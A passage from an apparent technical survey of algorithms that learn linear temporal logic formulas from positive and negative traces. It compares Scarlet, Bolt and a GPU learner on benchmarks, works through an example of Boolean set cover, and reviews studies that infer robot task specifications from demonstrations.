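In 2022, Raha and colleagues compared Scarlet with the SAT-based learner of Neider and Gavran and with a version of SYSLITE they adapted to future-time operators. They turned off "until" in both. The 256 samples came from eight common specification patterns, and each had 50 to 2,000 traces of 8 to 15 steps.

Earlier benchmarks drew traces at random and labelled them with a target formula, but a much smaller formula could often separate the positive traces from the negative ones. Raha and colleagues instead converted each target formula into an automaton and used it to generate accepted and rejected traces.

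Within 900 seconds per sample, Scarlet timed out on 13 samples, SYSLITE on 36 and the SAT-based learner on 85. Scarlet was faster than the SAT-based learner on every sample and faster than SYSLITE on all but eight. All three finished on 170 samples, with formulas of size 7 or less. Scarlet's formula was as small as the others' on 150 of these and larger on 20, with an average size of 3.21 compared with 3.07 for the others. The target formulas were small and belonged to the LTL fragment that Scarlet searches, so this test gives little evidence about larger formulas or tasks that need "until".

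A second test used two formulas of size 8 that describe a robot's route. Scarlet could learn "visit three rooms in any order" from up to 50,000 traces of ten steps, but it failed to learn "visit three rooms in this order" from 6,000 or more. The first formula joins three directed formulas of length 1, while the second is a single directed formula of length 3, which Scarlet reaches much later. With 200 traces, the running time grew almost exponentially as the number of rooms rose from two to five.

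The anytime property was useful in these tests. For five rooms in any order, Scarlet found the exact target formula after 0.7 seconds on average, then ran until the time limit without finding a smaller one. On the 243 samples of the first test where it finished, it found its final formula after 10.8 seconds on average and stopped after 25.2, though a user could not have known that the formula was final when it was found.

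### From formulas to sets of traces

Bathie and colleagues' learner, Bolt, doesn't restrict the kind of formula at the start. It works in five steps:

1. Enumerate all formulas up to size 8, including those with "until" and negation. As in other bottom-up learners, each formula has a table of its truth values at every step, and observationally equivalent formulas count once. If one of the formulas separates the sample, it is minimal, and Bolt returns it.
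2. Otherwise, reduce each table to one bit per trace, which records whether the formula is true at step 1.
3. Discard formulas that another formula can replace without any loss.
4. Join the remaining formulas with ∧ and ∨, keeping only the most promising results of each size.
5. If this fails, split the sample and solve the parts separately.

The second step is possible because Bolt adds no temporal operators from then on. Whether φ ∧ ψ is true at step 1 of a trace depends only on whether φ and ψ are true there. For 64 traces of 64 steps, the data for each formula shrinks from 512 bytes to 8. Many formulas with different tables also have the same values at step 1, so Bolt can discard more duplicates.

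The remaining problem is Boolean set cover. Each formula is now a set of traces with a size, and the aim is to find the smallest combination that contains every good trace and no bad one.

### A worked example

Suppose the good runs are ccs, css and cccs, and the bad runs are ctcs, ccc and cct. To keep the example short, let the enumeration stop at size 2 instead of 8, and use only ¬, X, F and G in front of a letter. There are then 15 formulas with 14 different tables, but only eight different rows of bits:

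| Formula | ccs (good) | css (good) | cccs (good) | ctcs (bad) | ccc (bad) | cct (bad) | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| c | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| s | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| X c | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| X s | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| X t | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| F s | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| F t | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| G c | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 |

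A quick test before the search begins shows whether any combination of the stored formulas can separate the good traces from the bad ones. For every pair of a good and a bad trace, some stored formula has to be true of the good one and false of the bad one. Here F s separates all six pairs that involve ccc or cct. The other three pairs involve the bad trace ctcs. X c separates it from ccs and cccs, and X s separates it from css, so all nine pairs pass.

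If a pair fails, every stored formula true of the good trace is also true of the bad one, and joining formulas with ∧ and ∨ cannot change this. Without X c, for instance, nothing in the table could distinguish ccs from ctcs. If all the pairs pass, one can build a solution by using ∧ to join all the formulas true of each good trace, then using ∨ to join the results. In the example this gives a formula of size 23. The test takes time proportional to the number of formulas times the number of pairs.

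The test can fail on a real sample even when the enumeration goes up to size 8. If the robot carries the cup for 12 steps in a good run and 13 in a bad one, and both runs end with the cup in the sink, a formula needs 12 X operators to distinguish them. A learner then has to store larger formulas before it can combine anything.

One formula dominates another if it is no larger and classifies correctly every trace that the other does. Replacing a dominated formula with the one that dominates it never makes a combination larger or less accurate, so the search can discard the dominated formula. In the table, s is false of every run, so it classifies all three bad runs correctly. X t, F t and G c are also false of every good run, and each misclassifies at least one bad run, so s dominates all three. The remaining formulas are c, s, X c, X s and F s. F s is more accurate than c but does not dominate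 it, because F s is larger.

Bolt uses beam search to find promising combinations. It builds combinations in order of size and keeps a fixed number of each size, choosing those that classify the most traces correctly. It also discards any combination that is equivalent to or dominated by an earlier one.

With a limit of three formulas per size, the search finds nothing new until size 5, where X c ∧ F s classifies five runs correctly and X c ∨ X s classifies four correctly. At size 8, it finds (X c ∧ F s) ∨ X s, which is true of all the good runs and none of the bad ones.

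The search fails with a limit of two. Among the formulas of size 2, it keeps F s and X s and drops X c, which classifies only three traces correctly. But X c is the only formula that distinguishes ccs from ctcs. A search that ranks formulas by the number of traces they classify correctly can therefore discard one that the solution needs.

If the search fails, Bolt randomly splits the larger of the two groups of traces, or the good traces if the groups are equally large. Suppose it puts ccs and cccs in one part and css in the other. On the first part, X s is false of every run, so it duplicates s and is discarded. That leaves room for X c, and the search finds F s ∧ X c. X s is enough for the second part. Joining the results with ∨ gives the same formula of size 8 as before.

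Splitting always leads to a solution if the pairs passed the test, because in the worst case Bolt ends up with one good and one bad trace at a time, and some stored formula separates them. The idea of splitting comes from the GPU program of Valizadeh and colleagues, but Bolt splits only the sets of traces and reuses the formulas it has already enumerated.

The minimal formula for this sample is c U s, which the enumeration would have found if it had gone up to size 3. The size at which Bolt switches from enumeration to combination is therefore its most important setting. Bathie and colleagues chose 8 after tests on a fifth of their benchmark tasks. A later switch caused more timeouts. With an earlier switch, Bolt solved about as many tasks but took longer and returned much larger formulas. They also set Bolt to keep 100 combinations per size and to split the sample once the combinations reach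 size 70.

### How much the reductions save

Comparing each formula with all the others to find every dominated one is too slow for a million formulas, because it takes about 10^12 comparisons.

Bolt instead picks the k formulas of each size that classify the most traces correctly, and checks only whether one of these dominates the formula in question. With k = 10 and sizes up to 8, this takes at most 80 comparisons per formula. This check misses some dominated formulas, which makes the later search slower but not incorrect.

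On 780 randomly chosen tasks, reducing the tables to one bit per trace left 3.54 times fewer formulas on average. The shortcut then reduced their number further:

| Candidates per size, k | Average further reduction |
|---|---|
| 3 | 3.45-fold |
| 5 | 4.07-fold |
| 10 | 4.97-fold |
| 25 | 5.94-fold |
| 50 | 6.60-fold |

Multiplying the averages gives a total reduction of roughly 12- to 23-fold. Because the search joins formulas in pairs, a 12-fold reduction leaves about 150 times fewer pairs to try in the first round.

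Bathie and colleagues also ran Bolt without its second stage, so it kept enumerating. That version either found a minimal formula or timed out, and it solved fewer tasks. The full version's formulas were only slightly larger.

### Where the hardness went

Boolean set cover is NP-complete. If every stored formula is false on all the bad traces, ∧ does not help, and the problem is ordinary set cover, which here means finding the fewest formulas that together cover all the good traces. Boolean set cover is therefore NP-hard. It is also in NP, because the solution given by the test for pairs has polynomial size and is easy to check.

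Bolt therefore moves the hardness into a subproblem. In the reduction by Bordais and colleagues for full LTL, a selection of k tools gives a formula of size 2k − 1. If four tools are enough, the formula has size 7 and Bolt's enumeration can find it. If five or more are needed, the formula has size at least 9, which is too large for the enumeration. Bolt then has to solve the original hitting set problem by beam search, which may not find the smallest selection.

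The subproblem is still easier to work with than the original. It contains no time steps or temporal operators, each candidate takes only a few machine instructions to evaluate, and the test for pairs shows in advance whether a solution exists. Bathie and colleagues suggest that the same method could help learn regular expressions, circuits or anything else that allows "and" and "or".

The drawback is that Bolt cannot put a temporal operator around a combination it has found. "Visit rooms 1, 2, 3 and 4 in this order" is a chain of size 11, which is too large for the enumeration. Bolt can join the chains for rooms 1, 2, 3 and for rooms 2, 3, 4, each of size 8, but a robot that visits rooms 2, 3, 4, 1, 2, 3 satisfies both without visiting all four in order. If the sample includes this run as a negative example, Bolt can add F(a₁ ∧ F a₄), which requires visiting room 4 after room 1. The resulting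 formula has size 23 and may still accept other wrong routes that the sample doesn't contain.

Very little is known about how close to minimal such combinations are. Boolean set cover includes set cover as a special case, so the logarithmic barrier applies to it too. Restricting the shape of the combination doesn't seem to help. According to *Inapproximability of a Pair of Forms Defining a Partial Boolean Function* (2021), a similar barrier applies to finding the shortest "or" of "and"s that fits labelled data, and to finding the smallest decision tree. Raha and colleagues left open whether their greedy method has any guarantee comparable to the greedy algorithm's factor of about ln(n) for set cover.

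## Benchmark comparisons of the learners

Until 2025 most groups tested their learners on their own samples, with different trace lengths, time limits and machines. In their 2024 talk, Valizadeh and colleagues complained that the existing benchmarks were too easy, since their program solved nearly all of them faster than they could measure. Bathie and colleagues then gathered all the public LTLf learning benchmarks they knew of, added a family of their own, and published the resulting 15,595 tasks together with Bolt.

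### A common suite of tasks

The suite has ten families. Each has one script that generates target formulas and another that generates good and bad traces for them. The second script usually samples them from an automaton built from the target, as in Scarlet's original tests. Traces have 16, 32 or 64 steps, and each task normally has 5, 20 or 100 traces of each label. In the Hamming family, which comes from the GPU learner's tests, each task has one good trace, and the bad traces are copies of it with a few facts changed.

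Each learner had 60 seconds per task, and a task counted as solved if the learner returned any separating formula in that time. Bathie and colleagues compare sizes by dividing the size of the returned formula by the size of the shortest one that Scarlet, Bolt or the GPU learner found for the same task in any run. A ratio of 1 means the formula is as short as the best known one, which may still be longer than minimal.

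| Family | Target formulas | Tasks | Scarlet solved | Bolt solved | Size ratio, Scarlet | Size ratio, Bolt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed formulas | common small patterns | 81 | 74 | 81 | 1.19 | 1.00 |
| Ordered Sequence | a₁ U (a₂ U (a₃ …)) | 2,160 | 1,188 | 2,160 | 1.70 | 1.00 |
| Subword | F(a₁ ∧ XF(a₂ ∧ …)) | 1,256 | 532 | 1,182 | 1.43 | 1.01 |
| Subset | F a₁ ∧ F a₂ ∧ F a₃ … | 1,800 | 1,304 | 1,082 | 1.17 | 1.00 |
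| Hamming | none, only near-identical traces | 500 | 3 | 304 | 1.65 | 1.16 |
| Single counter | rules for a counter | 46 | 17 | 22 | 1.40 | 1.05 |
| Double counter | rules for two counters | 18 | 7 | 7 | 1.09 | 1.00 |
| Nim | rules of the game Nim | 63 | 23 | 22 | 1.15 | 1.00 |
| Random conjuncts | small formulas joined by ∧ | 8,172 | 7,549 | 8,074 | 1.06 | 1.00 |
| Random Boolean combinations | patterns with F and X, joined at random | 1,499 | 771 | 1,440 | 1.24 | 1.08 |
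| All | | 15,595 | 11,468 | 14,374 | 1.15 | 1.01 |

Bolt solved 92% of the tasks and Scarlet 74%. More than half of the tasks belong to the Random conjuncts family, which is easy for both learners. On the remaining tasks, Bolt solved 85% and Scarlet 53%.

Some of the gap arises because Scarlet has no "until" operator. On the Ordered Sequence tasks it has to find formulas without "until", and these were 1.7 times as large as the best known formulas. Bolt solved all of these tasks, taking 0.28 seconds on average, which suggests that its enumeration up to size 8 was usually enough.

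The ranking reverses on the Subset family. Bathie and colleagues point out that its targets are exactly the kind of formula Scarlet searches for. Bolt's enumeration probably matters too. With four facts to find, the target has size 11, and Bolt has to finish enumerating formulas up to size 8 before it can start combining them, although each piece it needs has only size 2. With the seven operators ¬, X, F, G, ∧, ∨ and U, there are about 2 million formulas of size 8 over three propositions and about 85 million over ten, before any pruning. Scarlet, by contrast, generates the pieces F a₁, F a₂ and so on in its first round.

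Bolt was more than 100 times as fast as Scarlet on over 70% of the tasks, and its formulas were no larger on 98%. Yet its average time per solved task was 2.05 seconds, only about half of Scarlet's 4.21. The averages cover different tasks. Bolt finishes most tasks almost instantly, and its average comes largely from slow ones, including many that Scarlet never solved. (Bathie and colleagues give the number of tasks that only Bolt solved as 2,906, but this is the difference between the totals. Since Scarlet did better on Subset and Nim, the true number is at least 3,129.)

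The times for Scarlet run only until it outputs its last formula, typically long before it stops, which favours Scarlet. But Bolt is a compiled Rust program, while *Scalable Anytime Algorithms for Learning Fragments of Linear Temporal Logic* describes Scarlet as a prototype in Python, which is usually far slower, so a factor of 100 is not all due to the algorithm. Bathie and colleagues also chose Bolt's settings using a fifth of the suite, and the totals include that fifth. This is unlikely to have changed the results much, because there were only three main settings to choose.

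### The GPU learner and the effect of trace length

The GPU learner cannot handle traces of 64 steps, which excludes 4,557 tasks. It solved 10,948 (99%) of the other 11,038, while Bolt solved 10,259 (93%). In January 2025, before Bolt appeared, Neider and Roy called the GPU method perhaps the most scalable of all. The benchmark results support that assessment for these shorter traces.

The two learners took about the same time per solved task, 2.48 seconds for the GPU learner and 2.56 for Bolt. The GPU learner needs about 0.75 seconds to start, so Bolt is much faster on easy tasks. Bolt's average size ratio was 1.02, compared with 1.09 for the GPU learner, but Bathie and colleagues warn against drawing strong conclusions from this difference because the GPU learner has fewer operators. They also expect Bolt's method to run well in parallel, but leave a GPU version for future work.

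Subtracting these results from Bolt's totals shows how it did on the tasks with 64 steps:

| Family | GPU learner, 16 or 32 steps | Bolt, 16 or 32 steps | Bolt, 64 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordered Sequence | 1,440 of 1,440 | 1,440 of 1,440 | 720 of 720 |
| Subset | 1,174 of 1,200 | 710 of 1,200 | 372 of 600 |
| Hamming | 308 of 320 | 284 of 320 | 20 of 180 |
| Random conjuncts | 5,442 of 5,448 | 5,366 of 5,448 | 2,708 of 2,724 |
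| Random Boolean combinations | 1,226 of 1,235 | 1,188 of 1,235 | 252 of 264 |
| All ten families | 10,948 of 11,038 | 10,259 of 11,038 | 4,115 of 4,557 |

Outside the Hamming family, Bolt solved 93% of the tasks with traces of 16 or 32 steps and 94% of those with traces of 64. In the Hamming family, its success rate fell from 89% to 11% with the longer traces.

The likely reason is that Hamming tasks need larger formulas as traces get longer, because the formula must distinguish one particular trace from slightly altered versions of it. In the other families, the target formula doesn't grow with the traces, so a short formula can separate long traces as easily as short ones.

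### SAT against enumeration

The suite does not include any SAT-based learner. *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (Roy and Huang, 2026) contains the most recent comparison of SAT with enumeration. The paper's active learner starts from ten labelled traces and keeps every formula up to a certain size that fits them. It then searches for a trace that satisfies one of these formulas but not another, gets the trace's label from a teacher, and discards the formulas that don't fit the label. It stops when all the remaining formulas are equivalent.

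The 36 target formulas have sizes from 2 to 7, with a negated proposition counted as one node. For 20 of them, any sequence of facts is allowed as a trace. The other 16 describe tasks in small simulated worlds, such as picking up a passenger in a taxi. The teacher was a program that evaluated the target formula. The learner ran five times on each target and identified it every time, using up to 5.1 million candidates.

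Roy and Huang built the set of candidates by bottom-up enumeration and with a SAT solver, and compared the two methods on the 20 targets with unrestricted traces. Each run includes about 0.7 seconds of start-up time.

| Target size | Largest candidate | Enumeration | Memory | SAT | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6 | 0.9 s | 290 MB | 1.6 s | 356 MB |
| 6 | 7 | 1.8 s | 350 MB | 3.0 s | 415 MB |
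| 7 | 8 | 8.8 s | 702 MB | 22.4 s | 486 MB |
| 7 | 9 | 70 s (one run) | 3.5 GB | 2 of 8 runs finished in 600 s | 579 MB |
| 7 | 10 | not tested | – | none of 8 finished | 709 MB |

Enumeration was faster at every size, but each extra node multiplied the number of formulas by roughly seven to ten. The time and memory enumeration used, excluding start-up, grew at a similar rate. If memory use grew eightfold again, candidates up to size 10 would need roughly 25 GB, and the computer had 24 GB. The SAT solver doesn't store the formulas, so its memory use grew slowly.

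These times only partly reflect how long passive learning would take. In all 16 of the larger SAT runs, the learner had already found a formula equivalent to the target and spent the rest of its time excluding, one by one, other encodings of the same formula or of equivalent ones. A passive learner can skip this step because it stops at its first solution.

### What makes a learner fail

Formula size has the clearest effect. Ielo and colleagues gave several programs an hour each to learn from 18 event logs, which described attacks on mobile networks and security policies. Most logs had 500 good and 500 bad traces, and the largest had about 48,000 events. The table shows how long their own program took on some of the logs.

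| Size of target formula | Propositions | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 3 (six logs) | 18 to 26 | 3 to 6 s |
| 7 (three logs) | 2 or 3 | 8 to 32 s |
| 7 (three logs) | 22 to 27 | 23 to 63 s |
| 10 (one log) | 3 | more than an hour |

Every program in the test failed on the log whose target formula had size 10. This is consistent with a regression over all 18 logs, in which running time grew exponentially with formula size and depended less on the number of propositions and the number of events. The sample is small, and Ielo and colleagues had to give their program the maximum formula size in advance.

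The size of the alphabet is the second factor, and its effect depends on the size of the target formula. If the target has size 3, a learner never reaches the sizes at which a large alphabet produces millions of formulas. Bolt's results on Subset suggest that the alphabet matters more for larger targets, though Bathie and colleagues don't break down their results by the number of propositions.

More traces mainly increase the computation needed to check each formula. In the tests with up to 131,072 traces of each label, the GPU learner handled the samples but Scarlet ran out of memory, so the number of traces is a problem for some programs, while formula size is a problem for all of them. The suite can't test this further because its largest samples have only 100 traces of each label.

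It also has no very long traces. Zhang and colleagues note that Texada can process traces with thousands of events, but Texada only has to fill in a template.

Published limits on the size of formulas Scarlet can learn are hard to compare. Valizadeh and colleagues wrote in 2024 that Scarlet cannot reliably learn formulas larger than size 10, and Bathie and colleagues put the limit at 15 a year later. Neither group says how it arrived at its number. Scarlet may not have a single size limit, since its search depends more on a formula's shape than on its size. In its original tests, Scarlet learned the formula for visiting three rooms in any order much more easily than the formula for visiting them in a fixed order, though both have size 8.

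### What a solved task means

A learner solves a task in the suite by finding a formula that separates the positive traces in the sample from the negative ones. Bathie and colleagues report running time and formula size, but not whether the formula was equivalent to the target that generated the traces.

With few traces, a small formula can easily fit by chance. There are 1,024 ways to label ten traces as good or bad, and 1,731 formulas of size at most 5 over three letters with the operators F, G, X, ∧ and ∨. Many of these formulas agree with one another, so this is only a rough comparison, but it suggests that ten traces are too few to identify a target of even moderate size. Roy and Huang's experiments confirm this. After ten random traces, their learner needed an average of 0.6 more labels for targets of size 2 and 10.9 more for targets of size 7.

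Adding random traces doesn't always help. Roy and Huang also tested a version of their learner that compares its current formula with only three rivals at a time and usually uses fewer labels. In the simulated worlds, this version stopped at a wrong formula in 135 of 320 runs. Checking each wrong formula against up to 300 more random traces from the same world exposed only 21 of them. The rest disagreed with the target on at most about 0.2% of random traces. When any sequence of facts was allowed as a trace, 60 random traces were enough to expose all 44 wrong formulas.

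A robot moving at random in a small world rarely gets into the situations where two similar rules differ. The suite instead samples from an automaton, which guarantees enough traces that violate the formula, but these traces may not come close to satisfying it. *Characterizing LTL Formulas by Examples (full version)* (2026) distinguishes samples that a formula merely fits from samples that characterize it. A sample characterizes a formula if no formula in the chosen class with a different meaning also fits the sample. The suite's samples don't guarantee this, so the number of solved tasks is an upper bound on how often the learner would recover the intended specification.

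Sometimes no sample can distinguish two formulas. In the taxi world, "the passenger arrives" and "the taxi picks up the passenger, and then the passenger arrives" hold on the same possible runs, because no passenger can arrive without being picked up. Roy and Huang count either formula as correct. The difference matters only if the formula is later used in a world where passengers can arrive in other ways.

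### Samples from the hardness proofs

None of the ten families comes from a hardness proof, and the samples in those proofs are quite different from the suite's. In the three-letter reduction with four tools, the positive word has 125 letters, about twice the suite's maximum, and every separating formula has at least 156 nodes. The Hamming tasks come closest, since several of the reductions also use one positive word and many negative words that resemble it. But in the reductions, each negative word can be rejected in several ways, and the hard part is choosing ways that work for many words at once. A Hamming task leaves less choice, because each negative trace differs from the positive one in only a few facts. It is hard mainly because the formula has to describe so much of the trace.

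A benchmark family that tests the choice directly would be easy to add. The reduction by Bordais and colleagues for full LTL could supply the samples. A problem with 30 tools would give 60 propositions, and if the smallest selection had ten tools, the minimal formula would have size 19, so Bolt would have to rely on its beam search. Its results on these tasks would measure how well the search handles the part of the problem that has been proved hard, which its results on randomly sampled traces cannot do.

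### Learners from 2026

The newer learners don't change the ranking of Scarlet, Bolt and the GPU learner, because their tests don't overlap with the tests behind that ranking. Ielo and colleagues compared their program with SYSLITE and with their own answer-set encodings. Their program and SYSLITE's enumerative solver each solved 17 of the 18 logs, and their program was faster on 11 of those 17. SYSLITE's SAT-based algorithm solved nine. The researchers required every formula to begin with "always", so they left out a recent enumerative learner that has no option to require this.

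The program by Kouteili and colleagues learns from looped traces, while Scarlet and Bolt learn from finite ones, so their benchmarks are not directly interchangeable. Roy and Huang's learner chooses its own traces, which a fixed benchmark suite doesn't allow. Among passive learners for finite traces, the GPU learner has the best results on traces of up to 32 steps, and Bolt has the best results on traces of 64 steps.

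## Studies that infer robot and human tasks from demonstrations

In a demonstration study, the traces are meant to come from a robot or a person carrying out a task, whereas the benchmark suite draws its traces from formulas its designers already know. A demonstration study may have no negative traces, because it can be unsafe to ask someone to crash a robot or spill a drink on purpose.

### Runs labelled as successes and failures

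The most recent study, published by Fahim and colleagues in July 2026, has "demonstrations" in its title but involves no robot or person. A program generated good and bad traces from a known formula and then altered some of the recorded facts. The tests covered the rule for a heating and cooling system and six common patterns over two propositions. Users could require certain propositions.

The new method did not return a formula equivalent to the correct one in any of the ten tests. For G(x₁ → G x₀), which means "once x₁ holds, x₀ holds from then on", it took 4.3 seconds to return G(x₁ → x₀), which requires x₀ only at the steps where x₁ holds. For F x₀, it returned x₀. The tolerance for misclassified groups, between 14% and 25%, probably contributed to these errors. The largest formula it returned has nine nodes and took 73 seconds to find. Fahim and colleagues don't state how many traces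 they used or how long the traces were.

Ghiorzi, Colledanchise and colleagues (2023) worked with R1, a real humanoid robot, in *Learning Linear Temporal Properties for Autonomous Robotic Systems*. R1 has to take an item from a person and carry it to a destination before its battery runs out, recharging on the way if necessary. A run is positive if the robot completes the task and negative if it fails.

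The robot's log contains its position, its battery level and whether it is holding something. A program turns these into 12 propositions: one for the grip, three for the battery level in binary, and four for each of the two coordinates. Since the log often repeats states, the program also deletes consecutive duplicates, which shortens the traces by a factor of up to 86. Without this step, the learner had found nothing on one sample after 16 hours. After the deletion, the operator X refers to the next change in the log instead of the next moment.

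The learner by Ghiorzi and colleagues tests all formulas in order of size, with no restriction on their form. It skips a formula if a known rule, such as the equivalence of ¬F φ and G ¬φ, shows that a shorter or already tested formula has the same meaning. This removes fewer candidates than observational equivalence would. The program usually runs out of memory above size 12 to 14. A GPU version was no faster, which they attribute to the loops and branches in their evaluation of formulas. The shifts that Valizadeh and colleagues introduced a year later avoid both loops and branches.

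In the first simulation, the learner found a formula of size 5, which Ghiorzi and colleagues interpret as "the robot eventually reaches the area around the destination". The formula itself requires two of the four binary digits of the x coordinate to be 0 at some step, which is true in four separate strips of the map. It works because no failed run in the sample entered any of these strips.

It also ignores the battery, so the researchers disabled the two propositions it used and ran the learner again. With x₃ for the third digit of the x coordinate, y₁ for the first digit of the y coordinate, and b₁ and b₂ for the first two digits of the battery level, the new formula was

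F(x₃ ∧ X(y₁ ∧ (b₁ ∨ b₂))).

The last part means that the battery is at least 25% full, and the rest describes approximately where the robot enters the kitchen, which contains the destination. The formula correctly rejects a run in which R1 entered the kitchen with too little charge. It has size 9 and took about 32 seconds and 200 megabytes to find, more than any other formula in these experiments. But the learner found it only after people had looked at the first answer and removed the propositions that answer used.

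A second simulation, set in a museum, tested whether the learner could identify the cause of a failure. When the researchers blocked the way to the person with the item, the learner returned "the robot eventually grasps something", as they had hoped. When they blocked the way to the kitchen, it returned FG x₂, where x₂ is the second digit of the x coordinate. On a finite trace, this means that the robot ends up in a certain part of the map. Blocking the charging station gave the same formula, because those runs also ended outside the kitchen. The smallest formula described a symptom common to both failures, and the researchers again had to disable a proposition to get a different one.

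Ghiorzi and colleagues report replicating the simulated results with the real robot. They also had a person refuse to hand over the item, and the learner again returned "the robot eventually grasps something". They don't say how many runs each sample contained, though they expect robots to produce tens of traces with hundreds of steps each.

### Templates for setting a table

The learning problem needs a different definition when there are no negative traces because, as Neider and Roy point out, the smallest formula true of every positive trace is "true". One remedy they describe is to fix a maximum size and, among the formulas up to that size that are true of every positive trace, look for one with no strictly stronger alternative. The earlier demonstration studies used other remedies, most of which also narrowed the search.

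The best-known example is setting a dinner table, from Shah, Kamath and colleagues, in *Bayesian Inference of Temporal Task Specifications from Demonstrations* (2018). There are eight pieces, such as plates, a fork and a mug, and a centrepiece that the demonstrator must not touch. Every candidate formula is a conjunction of clauses of these forms:

- G τ, "τ always holds", for instance that the demonstrator's wrists stay away from the centrepiece.
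- π → F ω, "if the meal requires this piece, the piece is eventually in place".
- π₁ → (¬ω₂ U ω₁), "if the meal requires piece 1, piece 2 is not in place until piece 1 is".

The learner is given all the propositions in advance and only has to choose which clauses to include. It also restricts the possible orders. In one version, the pieces form separate chains, and the order is fixed within each chain but not between chains. Eight pieces can be arranged this way in 394,353 ways, which gives about 200 million formulas when combined with the choices for the other clauses.

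There are still too many formulas to test one by one with a slow program, so the learner draws 10,000 random samples, favouring formulas with high scores. The running time therefore depends on the number of samples and demonstrations but not on the number of possible formulas. However, the best formula may not be among the samples.

The score rewards restrictive formulas. Adding a clause to a formula doubles the factor that each demonstration contributes to its score, if the demonstration also satisfies that clause. Rewarding restrictiveness is almost the opposite of seeking a minimal formula, and it prevents the learner from returning "true".

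Shah and colleagues used motion capture to track the pieces and the demonstrators' wrists in 71 demonstrations, all of them correct. Six people gave these demonstrations, according to a longer version of the study, *Supervised Bayesian Specification Inference from Demonstrations* (2021). The correct rule was to avoid the centrepiece, place every piece the meal required, and put down the large plate, then the small plate, then the bowl. Written in the template, this rule has 12 clauses and 63 nodes. With separate chains, it was among the learner's five best candidates in every test.

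In another version, which allowed the orders to branch like trees, the learner's best formula from all 71 demonstrations included an extra clause requiring the fork to be placed before the spoon. The task did not require this order, but 67 of the demonstrations happened to follow it. The scoring lets one violation cancel four demonstrations in favour, so the four violations were far too few to rule the clause out. A learner that sees only successful demonstrations can easily mistake a habit the demonstrators share for a requirement.

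Shah and colleagues tested their learner on a simulated task in which an agent visited four or five places and avoided threats. It took ten minutes to learn from five demonstrations and 90 minutes from 50. For comparison, they ran TempLogIn, which tests formulas in order of length and also needs negative examples. TempLogIn finished in 33 minutes with three clauses but found none of the required behaviour, and it did not finish in 24 hours with five. In the reviews published with the paper (NIPS, 2018), one reviewer called the experiments far too simple and saw little evidence that the method would scale to multi-stage robot tasks.

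The longer version adds negative examples and a harder task. An expert judged whether teams of pilots had achieved each of three objectives in 24 simulated air-combat exercises, and the learner had to reproduce these judgments from 11 propositions. When it trained on 18 exercises at a time and predicted the other six, its F1 scores (a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 1) were between 0.67 and 0.88, while neural networks reached at most 0.53. The formulas again contained superfluous clauses. One objective was to lose no more than 25% of the friendly aircraft, but the learned formula also required the strike aircraft to release their weapons, because this often happened in successful missions.

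### Comparing a demonstrator with random behaviour

*Learning Task Specifications from Demonstrations* (Vazquez-Chanlatte, Jha and colleagues, 2017) rules out the formula "true" in another way, by giving high scores to formulas that the demonstrations satisfy much more often than random actions would. Random actions always satisfy "true", so it gets the lowest possible score.

In one paper's example, a robot moves on a grid with lava, water, drying tiles and charging tiles. The robot starts with the requirements to avoid lava and reach a charging tile. A human operator provides five unlabelled demonstrations to teach it not to recharge while wet. The learner chooses from 930 formulas, which a small grammar generates from four colours and the past-time operators "historically", "once" and "since".

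Estimating how often random actions satisfy a formula takes about 0.4 seconds, so the learner skips this step where it can. If formula A implies formula B and the same demonstrations satisfy both, A scores at least as high as B because random actions can't satisfy A more often. The learner can therefore skip B. A SAT solver determines beforehand which formulas imply which. This reduced the number of estimates from 930 to 172, and the search took about 95 seconds.

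The learner found the intended rule, which has size 10: whenever the robot is on a charging tile and has been in water, it has not been in water since it last visited a drying tile. (The grammar as printed does not allow "once" inside another operator, so it cannot generate this formula. The program must have used a slightly richer one.)

Two later papers from this line of work address different computational difficulties. *Maximum Causal Entropy Specification Inference from Demonstrations* (Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia, 2019) reduces the running time from exponential to polynomial in the number of steps in an episode by storing the possible courses of events in a compact diagram. This makes long demonstrations faster to process but doesn't reduce the number of candidate formulas. *Demonstration Informed Specification Search* (2021) turns the task into a series of problems of learning from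 labelled examples, such as finding a small automaton that fits them.

### Cheaper paths as negative examples

The study closest to the exact learners is Chou, Ozay and Berenson (2020), *Explaining Multi-stage Tasks by Learning Temporal Logic Formulas from Suboptimal Demonstrations*. It adapts Neider and Gavran's encoding and generates its own negative examples. Its main assumption is that people don't waste much effort, so the demonstrator would have taken a much more efficient path if one were good enough.

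The method alternates between a solver and a path planner:

1. The solver looks for a formula with n distinct subformulas that is true of the demonstrations and false of all negative examples found so far.
2. The planner looks for a path that satisfies this formula but costs much less than a demonstration.
3. If there is one, the formula must lack some requirement. The path becomes a negative example, and the solver tries again.
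4. If there is none for any demonstration, the method returns the formula. If the solver runs out of formulas, n increases by one.

If a demonstrator went out of their way to visit a region, the formula must account for the visit. This further condition shortens the search because the solver can reject many formulas without needing the planner to find a more efficient path.

The main experiment was to teach a robot arm with seven joints to serve a drink. The arm had to press the button on a tap, grasp the cup and take it to the customer, keeping the cup upright after grasping it. Chou and colleagues recorded two human demonstrations in virtual reality and allowed for these to be up to 70% worse than optimal. They gave the learner six propositions, two of them irrelevant to the task, and good estimates of the regions the propositions described.

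Its first candidate let the arm visit the tap and the cup in either order, and required the cup to be upright only from the moment it reached the customer. The planner found more efficient paths that tilted the cup or went to the cup first. The second candidate corrected the tilt, and the third was the intended rule. Each round took 30 minutes. Chou and colleagues added operators for "p before q" and "p from the time of q onwards", and with these, this rule has 11 distinct subformulas. With the ordinary operators, it has 15 distinct subformulas and 18 nodes.

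In a smaller test, a simulated robot had to fetch a mug, go to the coffee machine and then go to a goal while avoiding two obstacles. On one floor plan, the shortest route passed the coffee machine before the goal, so a single demonstration couldn't show that this order mattered, and the learner left it out. On a second floor plan, the demonstrated route doubled back to reach the coffee machine first. From the two demonstrations together, the learner found the whole rule, which has 20 nodes.

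Chou and colleagues also used four demonstrations to learn a rule for a drone that inspects a building. The drone had to visit three regions without hitting the building, and learning the rule took 44 minutes. With only one demonstration, the learner confused the building with one of the regions, because it had to infer the regions' locations as well as the task.

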